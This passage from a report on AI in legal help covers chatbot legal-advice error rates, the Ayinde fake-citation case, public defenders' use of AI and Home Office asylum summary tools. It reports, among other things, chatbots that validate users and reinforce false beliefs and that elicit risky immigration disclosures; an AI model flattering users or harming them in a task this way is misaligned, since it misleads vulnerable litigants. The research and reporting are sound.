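Major errors matter more to a litigant than minor ones. One response with a minor error correctly stated that a Los Angeles tenant's landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. The lawyers also graded the summary of the law, not the advice, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a user would have been misled.

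Housing had the highest error rate, at 65%, and employment the lowest, at 44%. The models cited Australia's national employment law 33 times and were wrong about 39% of the time. They cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and were wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on less text about the laws of smaller places, which would make the problem worst for local rules like those that govern evictions.

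The models almost never cited a law that did not exist. Their mistakes usually involved misdescribing a real law or pointing to the wrong part of it. Asking again might help expose such mistakes, though a model can also repeat the same one. Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and found that answers repeated in identical words were much less likely to contain errors.

These models are now two years old, and their successors are considerably more capable. The pattern may have lasted longer than the percentages.

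### How 2026 models do

Recent models score well on legal exams, but open questions are still difficult for them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the leading models answered closed questions well, but none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on free-text analysis. How fluent and relevant an answer looked did not indicate whether it was correct. Human experts have not yet validated that scoring. In *LexRubric* (2026), a mainly Chinese benchmark, most strong models did better on exam questions than on consultations, where people's accounts are longer and less orderly.

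The best model in *Legal Research Bench* (2026) met every grading requirement 42.9% of the time on demanding research questions written by practising lawyers. Meeting every requirement is a high standard, and models often earned much of the credit on the other questions. Most people's questions are easier than these, but the lawyers had stated theirs clearly.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, by Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), is the closest look at how current chatbots deal with ordinary people's problems. They took 65 court cases about people accused of practising law without a licence and rewrote each victim's situation as a request to a chatbot, with two follow-ups. They tested these requests on 23 models from 2023 to 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

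Another AI model classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice rather than information. Newer models gave legal advice more often. The rate for Claude Fable 5 was 35.6 percentage points higher than for Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out before Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The policy change may be the reason, but Fable 5 is also a far more capable model.

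Escher and colleagues did not calculate an accuracy rate for the chatbots' advice, but they asked four lawyers to assess it by reading ten conversations each. The lawyers found some invented documents and wrong statements of law, and were at least as worried about questions the chatbots had failed to ask.

When people described a car accident, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries. The lawyer who read those conversations said that clients tend to talk about broken bones and need prompting about other injuries. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots, including the newest, suggested legal moves such as filing for bankruptcy. Those suggestions may have been legally correct, but a foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the homeowners' finances, since some would do better to gain time and sell the house themselves.

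In immigration cases, chatbots sometimes put users at risk by asking for too much information. One offered to fill in a form and asked whether the user had overstayed a visa or had ever been arrested. A lawyer must keep such answers confidential, and the law protects them from disclosure, but these protections don't cover what a person tells a chatbot.

The sample was small, with four lawyers and 40 conversations, and some of the conversations came from old models. The cases were also difficult, because each had already ended up in court. Lawyers also have an interest in the matter. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers start more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that officials report few serious injuries. Even so, Lou and Shin's argument would predict the missed questions, and the problem persisted in the newest models.

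### Why users miss the errors

A litigant who looks up the statute a chatbot cites must still work out whether it is the right one for their case. Escher and colleagues cite research in which lay people often did not check at all, or checked by asking another chatbot.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested how people respond to legal advice from AI in three experiments with 288 people. In one example, a neighbour who has repeatedly failed to get planning permission seems about to knock down a house with a hired digger and pass it off as an accident. A lawyer's answer relied on section 57 of Britain's planning act, and the AI's on section 196. Few lay readers could tell which was more relevant.

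Participants rated how willing they would be to act on each answer. When they did not know which answers came from the AI and which from lawyers, they were significantly more willing to act on the AI's, and a second experiment found the same result. In a third, people could tell the two apart more often than chance, so a failure to notice the difference does not fully explain the preference.

People using a chatbot know that they are reading AI, so the experiment is better evidence of how persuasive the writing is than of blind faith in machines. It also measured only what people said they would do about someone else's problem. Still, it suggests that the style of a wrong answer will give a litigant little reason to doubt it.

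Warnings may not help much. Margaret Hagan, who studies legal design at Stanford, predicted that many people would rely too heavily on AI to explain the law despite disclaimers, according to Kuk and Harasta. Warnings also tend to become less common as a conversation continues. In tests by Escher and colleagues, 81% of responses suggested a lawyer or other outside help, but for a typical model the rate fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first and second replies. Mohseni and Spanakis found that 31.4% of users who wanted legal guidance first asked for it after their opening message. A chatbot could repeat the warning when it detects such a request, but naming a free service the user could call would be more useful.

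### What courts offer and require

American courts already make some allowances for people without lawyers. Shah and Levy explain that federal judges must read these litigants' filings generously and often overlook technical faults. Many courts have self-help centres that explain procedure, and the federal courts publish standard complaint forms. A plaintiff who cannot afford the $405 filing fee can ask for a waiver. These arrangements predate chatbots but also suit people who use one. Questions on a form about what happened, when and who was involved would draw out facts that a chatbot's draft may lack.

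Most rules on AI are aimed at lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. Shah and Levy say that most federal district courts now make attorneys certify whether they used AI. Judges have sanctioned some litigants without lawyers for citing invented cases. Sanctions may deter others, but they come after the error and do not teach anyone how to find future errors.

The judge therefore becomes the first neutral reviewer and has more to review. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the court's record of each filing, order and hearing) in the first 180 days of cases with a self-represented party. By mid-2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before AI. Cases were not taking longer to finish, so courts had kept up until then. According to ArentFox Schiff, some federal judges nevertheless call the trend an "existential threat" to the judiciary, while accepting that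 AI could widen access to justice.

Cohen-Sasson opposes banning self-represented litigants from using AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt the people AI helps. He suggests training court staff, sorting cases earlier and setting clear policies for AI-assisted filings. Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist federal district judges. Both proposals would help courts more than litigants. A check for missing facts and unverifiable citations before filing would reach litigants while they could still correct the complaint. Even a short check by self-help staff would do this, but many courts may not have the staff.

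The law has also not settled who is responsible when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. People who rely on a chatbot have no lawyer to sue for malpractice. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool, not a person. The insurer is suing as the target of those filings, not as a user of ChatGPT, so even a ruling in its favour might not settle what users could recover for bad advice.

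## Invented case citations at a London law centre

Unlike a litigant without a lawyer, a lawyer has a professional duty to check what a chatbot writes. In August 2024 a barrister working with Haringey Law Centre, a charity in north London, drafted a claim for a homeless man, citing five court cases that do not exist. Nobody raised a concern for more than five months. The barrister denied using AI, and the courts never established whether she had, but the case, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, is now the main English authority on lawyers' duty to check AI output.

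### The client and the five cases

Frederick Ayinde, who had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, had to leave his home of five years in May 2023. Ritchie (2025), the first judge to deal with the false citations, wrote in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* that Ayinde's GP had told Haringey Council that homelessness made the risks to his health ten times greater. The council decided he had no priority need for housing. He slept on park benches and other people's sofas, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack.

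A county court judge quashed the council's decision the next month. When the council still did not house Ayinde, the law centre brought a judicial review, a claim that a public body has acted unlawfully. In England a solicitor usually runs a case like this and hires a barrister to draft the legal arguments. The barrister here was Sarah Forey, still a pupil, or trainee.

One of her five invented cases, *El Gendi v Camden*, supposedly held that a council breached its duty if it refused temporary housing during a review. The reference number she gave belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 requires councils to provide such housing, although its wording is only that they "may".

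In October 2024 a deputy High Court judge allowed the claim to proceed and ordered the council to house Ayinde in the meantime, which it did. The council had missed the court's deadlines and never filed a defence. In February 2025 a new member of its legal staff could not find the five cases and asked for copies.

The law centre asked Forey for the copies several times, but she produced none. Instead she drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain it. She told the paralegal on the case that she was still learning, and asked whether the paralegal or the supervising solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, could review the draft. He approved it provided that "me" and "I" were changed to "we".

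### What the courts found about AI

At a hearing in April 2025, Forey told Ritchie that she kept copies of cases in a box and had dragged and dropped *El Gendi* into the claim from her own list. Ritchie rejected this because she could not have copied a case that does not exist. He found that she had included the cases in the claim without caring whether they were real. He made no finding on whether she had used AI, because she had not given sworn evidence or been cross-examined.

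Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each under a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs that their misconduct caused. He also cut the legal costs that the council owed Ayinde's side from £13,500 to £6,500, and had the transcript sent to the regulators of barristers and solicitors.

Two senior judges then considered whether to take the matter further, and gave their judgment that June in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). They noticed that the claim used the American spelling "emphasized", unlike Forey's letters, and that its prose was rather formulaic. Forey still denied using AI tools for research, but said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The judges had no evidence that the five cases came from such a summary.

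The judges thought that either Forey had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. They did not decide between the two, so the court did not find that the fake cases in *Ayinde* were AI hallucinations.

The judges chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because Forey was very junior and the people responsible for training and supervising her might also have been at fault. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board and Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and cleared the paralegal of blame.

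AI search summaries can mislead experienced lawyers too. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court, and the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to the report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### Who could have caught the error

The invented citations could have been caught in minutes on the National Archives' free website of court judgments, so Sharp gave little weight to Forey's possible lack of paid research tools. Forey said that nobody had checked any of her written work during her second six months as a pupil, but her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.

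Amadigwe had two chances to catch the invented citations. He missed the first because the law centre did not normally check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. That is understandable, because the centre hires barristers for expertise it lacks. But after the council wrote to say that the cases did not exist, he could have looked them up himself, and instead he approved Forey's reply.

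The council had the strongest motive to check the citations, and its search exposed the error. The error took almost six months to come to light because the council had barely taken part in the case. In the Los Angeles debt cases, there is usually no opponent to check citations.

The deputy judge who ordered the housing either did not notice the false citations or did not mention them. He may not have needed those cases, given the medical evidence and the county court's ruling. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which Sharp decided alongside *Ayinde*, the court did catch false citations. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the matter. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI.

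### A small office and a client with much to lose

Haringey Law Centre has minimal public funding, few staff and a very large caseload. Checking a barrister's work takes its staff away from other clients, while a big firm can give the job to a junior lawyer. Sharp accepted that the centre was overstretched, but said this made professional standards all the more important. She also noted that legal aid had paid for both solicitor and barrister in this case. It is fair to expect a quick search, but harder to expect a small office to read every case its barristers cite, although Amadigwe has now told his colleagues to check all their citations. The centre also needed its own lawyers for the second hearing, and Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) says the firm acted for it free of charge.

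Ayinde kept his temporary housing, but he could have lost it over false citations that he had no means of spotting. After finding them, the council invited his lawyers to withdraw the claim. A judge can also throw out a case over false citations, as one did in May 2025 after a former solicitor cited 25 cases that did not exist in his appeal. The false citations in Ayinde's case were unnecessary. Ritchie asked, "Why put a fake case in?" because he thought the argument about the medical evidence was a good one.

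### The duty to verify in England and the United States

Under *Ayinde*, lawyers in England and Wales who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's research must check it too, as they would a trainee's. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply, and judges may ask them what they did.

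The penalties include public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator and, for contempt, up to two years in prison. Sharp said that criticism alone would rarely be enough. She also said that the profession already had plenty of guidance on AI, and that the two cases showed guidance was not sufficient. Ahmed and Akhter report in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, has since set up a group to consider rule changes on AI in court documents.

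The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, advised managers in its 2024 Formal Opinion 512 to set clear policies on AI. It said the checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company. This sounds looser than the English rule, but the result is probably the same for a citation in a court filing, because the lawyer who signs the filing is responsible for it.

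American appeal courts went further in 2026. In *Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, one of the tools in the Berkeley legal aid trial, and the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk even with products from trusted legal suppliers. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source. The judges said they might have been more lenient if these lawyers had done so.

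### Why a person must be answerable

Even if AI becomes better than lawyers at citing cases, it cannot be held accountable for the mistakes that remain. Software has no licence to lose and no money to pay a costs order. A judge cannot question it about its honesty, and a client cannot sue it for negligence. Lawyers can face all of these consequences, so they have a reason to check citations, and a client who loses a case through a lawyer's carelessness can claim against that lawyer. Ahmed and Akhter therefore read *Ayinde* as placing accountability on the professional rather than the tool.

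One objection is that the law could make the company behind the tool answerable instead, as New York's chatbot bill would do for operators. Compensation from the company would help the client, but the company usually knows nothing about the case and has not promised the court that the filing is accurate.

A more serious problem is that the people responsible do not always check. Since 2023, American judges have fined lawyers for filing hallucinated material, but Vaquill's count of American decisions about such filings rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers were using AI by then, so penalties may still have prevented some errors. Blame can also fall on the most junior person involved, so it matters that Sharp asked the regulator to look into Forey's supervision as well as her conduct.

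### How many filings cite invented cases

The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. On 12 October, Vaquill counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 then recorded. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 (59%) of the US cases and lawyers for 587 (39%). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by a British barrister, provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to litigants in person and 18 to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

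These shares do not show that people without lawyers are more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

The number of cases may have started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mainly credits better AI. He had only 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but that figure will grow. The earlier figures may rise too. His database gained 150 entries in the six weeks after 12 October, more than it then held for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

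Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was merely alleged. The count therefore misses:

- false citations that nobody noticed
- cases that settled before a judge commented
- bad advice that never reached a court.

According to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an earlier version of the count amounted to about one in 41,000 US cases. This rate is a poor guide to risk because many of those cases, such as uncontested debt claims, probably contain little legal argument.

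Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But a count of invented citations leaves out other misuse of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

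### What software can check

Software can now find invented cases cheaply. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes two free tools from the Free Law Project. One looks up a citation and opens the case, and the other compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database. Courts could use a tool like this to check self-represented litigants' citations before they are filed.

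A similar tool for English cases would have flagged all five of Forey's citations, provided it compared names as well as reference numbers. If it had checked only numbers, it would have passed *El Gendi*, whose number belongs to a real case about business rates. It would not have detected that she had changed "may" to "must", which misstated the law at the centre of her first argument. It also would not have flagged the case she later said she had meant to cite instead of *El Gendi*, which is real but, as she admitted, concerns a different part of section 188.

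Errors like these may be becoming a larger share of the problem. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Matching software can catch a false quotation if it has the full judgment. To decide whether a case supports an argument, someone has to read the relevant passage and understand the argument. Law schools are beginning to teach this skill using AI output.

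A language model can help check a citation by comparing the judgment with the sentence that cites it, though it may misread both. A British tax tribunal suggested asking AI tools for the exact paragraph they rely on, so that a person can check it quickly. It also suggested telling a tool not to answer if unsure, but Sharp doubted that this would reduce the risk much.

Hicks describes two further problems that a lookup cannot solve. In recent tests, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings, which only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice. Models also relied on real decisions that other courts had since set aside. Commercial services that track such decisions come with paid research subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free version, which would be most useful to offices like Haringey's that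 have little money for research tools.

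## Public defenders and work that depends on a client's trust

American public defenders represent people accused of crimes who can't afford a lawyer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Gideon v. Wainwright* in 1963 that states must provide one. A defender studies the prosecution's evidence, looks for witnesses, negotiates with the prosecutor, explains the choices to the client, and argues the case if it goes to trial. This work requires information that a frightened client may leave out. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, but it can't supply what the client hasn't told the lawyer.

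Many defenders have very little time for any of this. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite lawyers in Utah with as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each and some in Louisiana with as many as 1,000 clients. That leaves a few hours per client, which can be less time than it takes to watch the video from a single case.

### Which tasks defenders would give to AI

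Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people between March 2025 and March 2026, in a study they first released in 2025 and later extended. Sixteen were current or former public defenders, including six law professors, and one was an investigator. All had tried AI tools, but 59% had not used them for work. Cost, office rules and poor results held them back, and every one of them worried about confidentiality.

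Evidence review was the most popular use for AI, and 16 of the 17 interviewees were eager for help with it. Body cameras and recorded phone calls produce hours of material in which little happens. One interviewee described 12 hours of video, about ten of them unrelated to the crime, and another had a case with over 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. AI can transcribe a recording, summarise it, or find the moment when an officer reads a suspect their rights.

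Three interviewees said their offices already used commercial tools to transcribe recordings. Defenders search the transcript for a word and play the recording at that point. This exposes errors in the passages they find, but someone would have to watch everything to discover what the search missed. Cheong and colleagues also warn that bias against African American English could distort transcripts of jail calls. Some prosecutors hand over unredacted evidence only if the defence agrees not to put it into an AI system.

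In legal research, eight interviewees saw a use for AI in surveying large amounts of law, such as how every state treats an insanity defence. But nine of the 17 found current tools unhelpful or unreliable. One said that the AI features in Westlaw and Lexis often cite real cases that don't support the point, an error that citation-matching software doesn't catch. Most interviewees drafted motions from templates or old motions, so AI drafting might save them little time.

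Some interviewees used AI to turn legal language into plain English for clients, and one suggested asking it to rewrite letters at the reading level of a 12-year-old. Others imagined flow charts that clients could keep. Nearly all said that a person still had to talk with the client. Those who taught students worried that beginners who relied on AI would never learn from an awkward pause or a client's harsh reaction.

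Public defenders also give clients non-legal help, such as finding them a drug programme or mental health care. One defender described a client who had grown up with a violent father. Once the judge could take this into account, the likely sentence fell from 5–10 years to 3–5. No interviewee saw a useful role for AI in this work, and they asked for more social workers instead.

Interviewees thought AI could help them prepare for court, for example by summarising a witness's earlier testimony. During a hearing, a lawyer can't stop to check a suggestion, so a tool would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Some courts also ban electronic devices.

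A few defenders would ask AI to set out the pros and cons of a defence strategy, but most were sceptical. The right strategy depends on what the client wants and on how local prosecutors and judges behave, and little of that is written down. One defender worked out strategy by discussing it with colleagues in their offices. Another pointed out that a first misdemeanour conviction in Washington, D.C. brings only a minor penalty, so pleading guilty gains the client almost nothing and leaves a lasting record.

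These interviews are good evidence of what the work involves but weaker evidence of what AI can do, since nobody tested the tools. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers directly and few replied, so the busiest defenders may be missing. Lawyers also have an interest in believing that the most skilled parts of their job need a lawyer, and the study included no clients, who might have disagreed.

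### A search tool for old briefs in New Jersey

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal research tool that some of the same researchers worked on with New Jersey's public defender office. The office first tried NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Experienced defenders asked it 100 questions, and 66% of the answers had problems. That figure includes answers that were only long-winded as well as those with invented citations, but the office still judged NotebookLM too unreliable.

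The team then built the OPD Resource Library, which finds passages and leaves the legal argument to the lawyer. Defenders with an unfamiliar case already asked colleagues for an old brief, the written argument that a lawyer submits to a court. The Library holds 2,896 appeal briefs from the past 25 years, along with internal documents and official directives, all divided into about 140,000 passages. It looks for passages close in meaning to the question, as Beagle+ does, and shows the best five.

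An AI summary of each result helps the defender decide whether to open the brief. The summary stays hidden until the defender expands it, carries a large warning that it may be wrong, and can't be copied and pasted. The Library runs on the state's own secure systems with open-source models, so no client details go to an outside company.

Defenders tested the search tool with 194 searches over three rounds and judged 66% of the results they assessed to be relevant. The tool did worst on keyword searches, such as a rule number, 38% of which gave unhelpful results. A search for "reverse 404b" also failed, returning only passages about the ordinary Rule 404(b). Prosecutors typically use the ordinary rule to bring in a defendant's past acts, while the "reverse" version lets the defence use somebody else's past acts to suggest that the defendant is innocent.

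A defender can ignore an irrelevant result but can't see a relevant passage that the search missed. Stammbach and colleagues measured these misses by building a public test from 170 of the defenders' searches and trying eight existing search models on it. The best model placed only 37% of the known relevant passages in its first five results. Training models on bar exam questions made them worse at defenders' searches, which supports Lou and Shin's view that exams are a poor guide to real legal work. The tests measured relevance, so it is still unclear whether the Library gives defenders more time with clients.

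### A meeting about a plea offer

Suppose a home care aide faces a shoplifting charge. She has a green card, which lets her live permanently in the United States, and a six-year-old son. The prosecutor offers a one-year suspended sentence if she pleads guilty, so she could go home today. She tells her public defender she wants to accept the offer.

The defender has to ask where she was born and what immigration papers she holds. The Supreme Court held in *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010) that defence lawyers must tell clients when a plea carries a risk of deportation. Under federal immigration law, a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", even if the court suspends the whole sentence. She would then have very few ways to avoid deportation. A sentence of 364 days would avoid that ground for deportation, though the conviction might still fall under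 another. Shortening the sentence by one day may matter more to her than anything else in the offer, and the prosecutor may be willing to agree to it.

The defender also asks about her job, because an employer that sends staff into people's homes may dismiss someone with a theft conviction. Other questions are who would look after her son if immigration officers detained her, and whether there is a custody case in which his father could use the conviction. A plea to a different charge might protect her immigration status and her job. A trial could clear her, but it could also end in a harsher sentence.

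When the defender asks who was with her at the shop, she hesitates and says nobody. The police report mentions a man waiting in a car. The hesitation may mean nothing, or her partner may have forced her to steal and she may be afraid of him. If so, she might have a defence or a reason for a lighter sentence, and it might not be safe for her to go home today. The defender could put the papers away, explain that the conversation is confidential, and ask again more gently.

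AI could do much of the preparation, such as finding the relevant minutes of shop video, listing the questions to ask, and drafting a note on the immigration consequences for a specialist to check. It might also notice that her answer conflicts with the police report, which a tired lawyer could miss. Cozier (2026), in *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, proposes that AI turn plea options into plain explanations and charts, with a person checking them, but this has not been tested. A chart for this client would need to distinguish what will happen from what might. The defender would then ask her to describe the offer in her own words, because a client who nods may not have understood, and the decision to plead guilty is hers.

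### Whether people feel heard by AI

Critics of AI in this kind of work often say it lacks emotional intelligence. That claim combines three things for which the evidence differs: producing sympathetic words, noticing what a person leaves unsaid, and owing that person loyalty.

Early legal tools were poor even at written conversation. Morgan, Paiement and colleagues (2018), in *A Chatbot Framework for the Children's Legal Centre*, built a prototype to help children in Wales explain a problem such as abuse or online bullying, so that a human adviser could take over. It classified messages almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. But the 14 people who tried it gave it an average of only 5.00 out of 10 for understanding them, compared with 7.42 for ease of use. In their comments, they blamed its stock replies, which moved to the next question without acknowledging what they had said.

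Morgan and colleagues do not say that the 14 participants were children, although people sometimes cite the 5.00 score as children's opinion. Adults had imitated children's language to help create the training data. The score also combines two questions, one of which asked how easy it was to rephrase something the chatbot had missed.

EQUALS, a tool that did not use an LLM, explained disability rights to people with mental health problems. Sasidharan and colleagues tested it with 22 people in 2013. According to Sargeant, seven learned from it that mental illness could count as a disability under Britain's Equality Act. But three became distressed while using it, and the researchers judged two unsuited to using it alone. Sargeant concludes that tools like this should come with human support. Both studies are very small and predate today's models.

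Recent models are much better at writing sympathetic words. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies about verbal harassment and rated how heard they felt. The average rating was 5.43 for replies from an LLM, 4.15 for those from human experts and 4.39 for those from other people. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments on relationship advice with 1,141 people in total. Readers thought the AI's advice showed more understanding and more concern to help, but it had no consistent advantage in seeming to share the person's feelings.

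People still value knowing that a human wrote to them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), described in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, reports nine experiments with over 6,000 participants, who rated AI-written replies as more supportive when the replies were labeled as human-written. Festor and colleagues found little such effect, perhaps because they tested advice, while the effect in the nine experiments came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings and care. Participants in the nine experiments also felt less supported if they suspected that AI had helped a human write the reply, so a client may find a defender's kind letter less supportive if they suspect that the defender used ChatGPT to polish it.

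Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between empathic replies from a human and from an AI. In four studies, participants chose the human more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard. The human replies in the first study came from undergraduate research assistants, but the third study included trained crisis responders. None of this research involved a defendant and a lawyer, who may work together for months with the client's liberty at stake.

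### What a client leaves unsaid, and who is loyal to her

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how well humans or AI notice what a client leaves out. In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, both the humans and the AI replied to a complete written description of someone's trouble. The woman with the plea offer has given an incomplete one. If she types "nobody", a chatbot can't see her hesitate, although it could still ask a good follow-up question. Lawyers who read conversations for Escher and colleagues found that current chatbots often don't. Developers can improve the questions chatbots ask, and a system that hears speech might detect a pause. It would still have to judge whether the pause meant fear, shame or tiredness, which lawyers also get wrong.

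Loyalty is an obligation, and a model would not acquire it by becoming more capable. One lawyer whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed said, "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines." A defender must keep the client's secrets and pursue the client's interests even when this is inconvenient for the court or unpleasant for the defender. A judge held New Mexico's chief public defender in contempt after his office, overwhelmed by its caseload, failed to appear in five cases.

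Prosecutors might be able to use a search warrant to obtain what a client has typed into a public chatbot. Lawmakers could change that, but confiding in a chatbot would still not oblige anyone to fight for her.

A loyal lawyer may also have to tell a client things she doesn't want to hear. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people. Of the 1,428 with a recent legal dispute, 16.3% had asked a chatbot about it, and 77 people shared their conversations. Many wanted reassurance as well as information, and some described feeling "lost and powerless". JUSTICE warns that chatbots trained to be friendly and validating may make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. A client might feel better after talking to one and be less prepared to hear that the evidence against her is strong. Defenders told Cheong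 and colleagues that they already have to talk clients out of ideas they got from ChatGPT.

### Clients who would rather tell a machine

One defender in the interviews said that people don't want to tell a computer their "deepest, darkest secrets", but some people do. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 American chatbot users in 2025. Most said that AI does not care about them or share their feelings, but they had still told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand their situation and was helpful. The study included only people who had already felt some empathy from a chatbot, so it does not show how common such openness is.

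The woman with the plea offer might find it easier to type that her partner had threatened her than to tell a lawyer she didn't know. A defender's office could offer a private questionnaire on its own secure system, with AI asking follow-up questions, and have the lawyer read the answers before meeting the client. The office would also need someone to respond quickly if an answer suggested danger. The distress among EQUALS users is a reason to let clients stop and speak to a person.

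An overworked lawyer may not listen either. A defender with 1,000 clients might have spent ten minutes with this woman, read her the offer and never asked where she was born. The defender would still have owed her a duty of loyalty, but it would have done her little good. Careful questions from a machine could be better than what such a client gets now, if a lawyer acts on the answers.

This is also the best argument for using AI on the video and the old briefs. Tech Policy Press' *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* quotes Jennifer Sellitti, who heads New Jersey's public defender office, as wanting AI to make lawyers "more human, not less". Whether it does depends on how offices use the hours they save. If they raise caseloads, as the British social care managers did, the client with the plea offer will still get ten minutes with a lawyer.

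## AI summaries in British asylum claims and benefit appeals

Caseworkers who decide asylum claims in Britain work largely from interview transcripts, and since April 2026 they have also had AI summaries of those transcripts. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, describes this as having a "human in the loop". A caseworker makes the decision, but reading the summary may influence it.

### The Home Office's two tools

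The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country, such as how the police treat religious converts, by searching and summarising the Home Office's country notes. The caseworker still has to open the full note.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models would probably misstate fewer facts, but their summaries would still include some details and omit others.

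### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of an AI summary tool and an AI search tool that ran between May and December 2024. For each tool, a test group in two offices used the AI and a comparison group worked without it. For the summary tool, the test group logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95. For the search tool, they logged 270 and 214.

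Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, taking about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case, 12 of them before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. These figures rely on caseworkers' own logs. The Home Office chose offices that were available to take part and does not say that it assigned people to the groups at random.

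Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Still, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. That figure seems to come from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

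The summaries also gave no page references, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search the transcript for its source, unlike a reviewer using the Default Assistant in Los Angeles.

The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from each group, found that a similar proportion met its standards, and concluded that the tools had not affected quality. Its conclusion about the summaries covers only those that had already passed a specialist's check. The Home Office does not give the size of the sample, and a small one could miss a modest effect. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but they may not have noticed an influence.

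### Why asylum claims turn on credibility

To qualify as a refugee, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as their religion or political opinions. People who flee can rarely prove this with documents. A protester beaten by police, for example, seldom receives a record of the beating. The main evidence is often the claimant's own account, and the caseworker has to decide whether to believe it.

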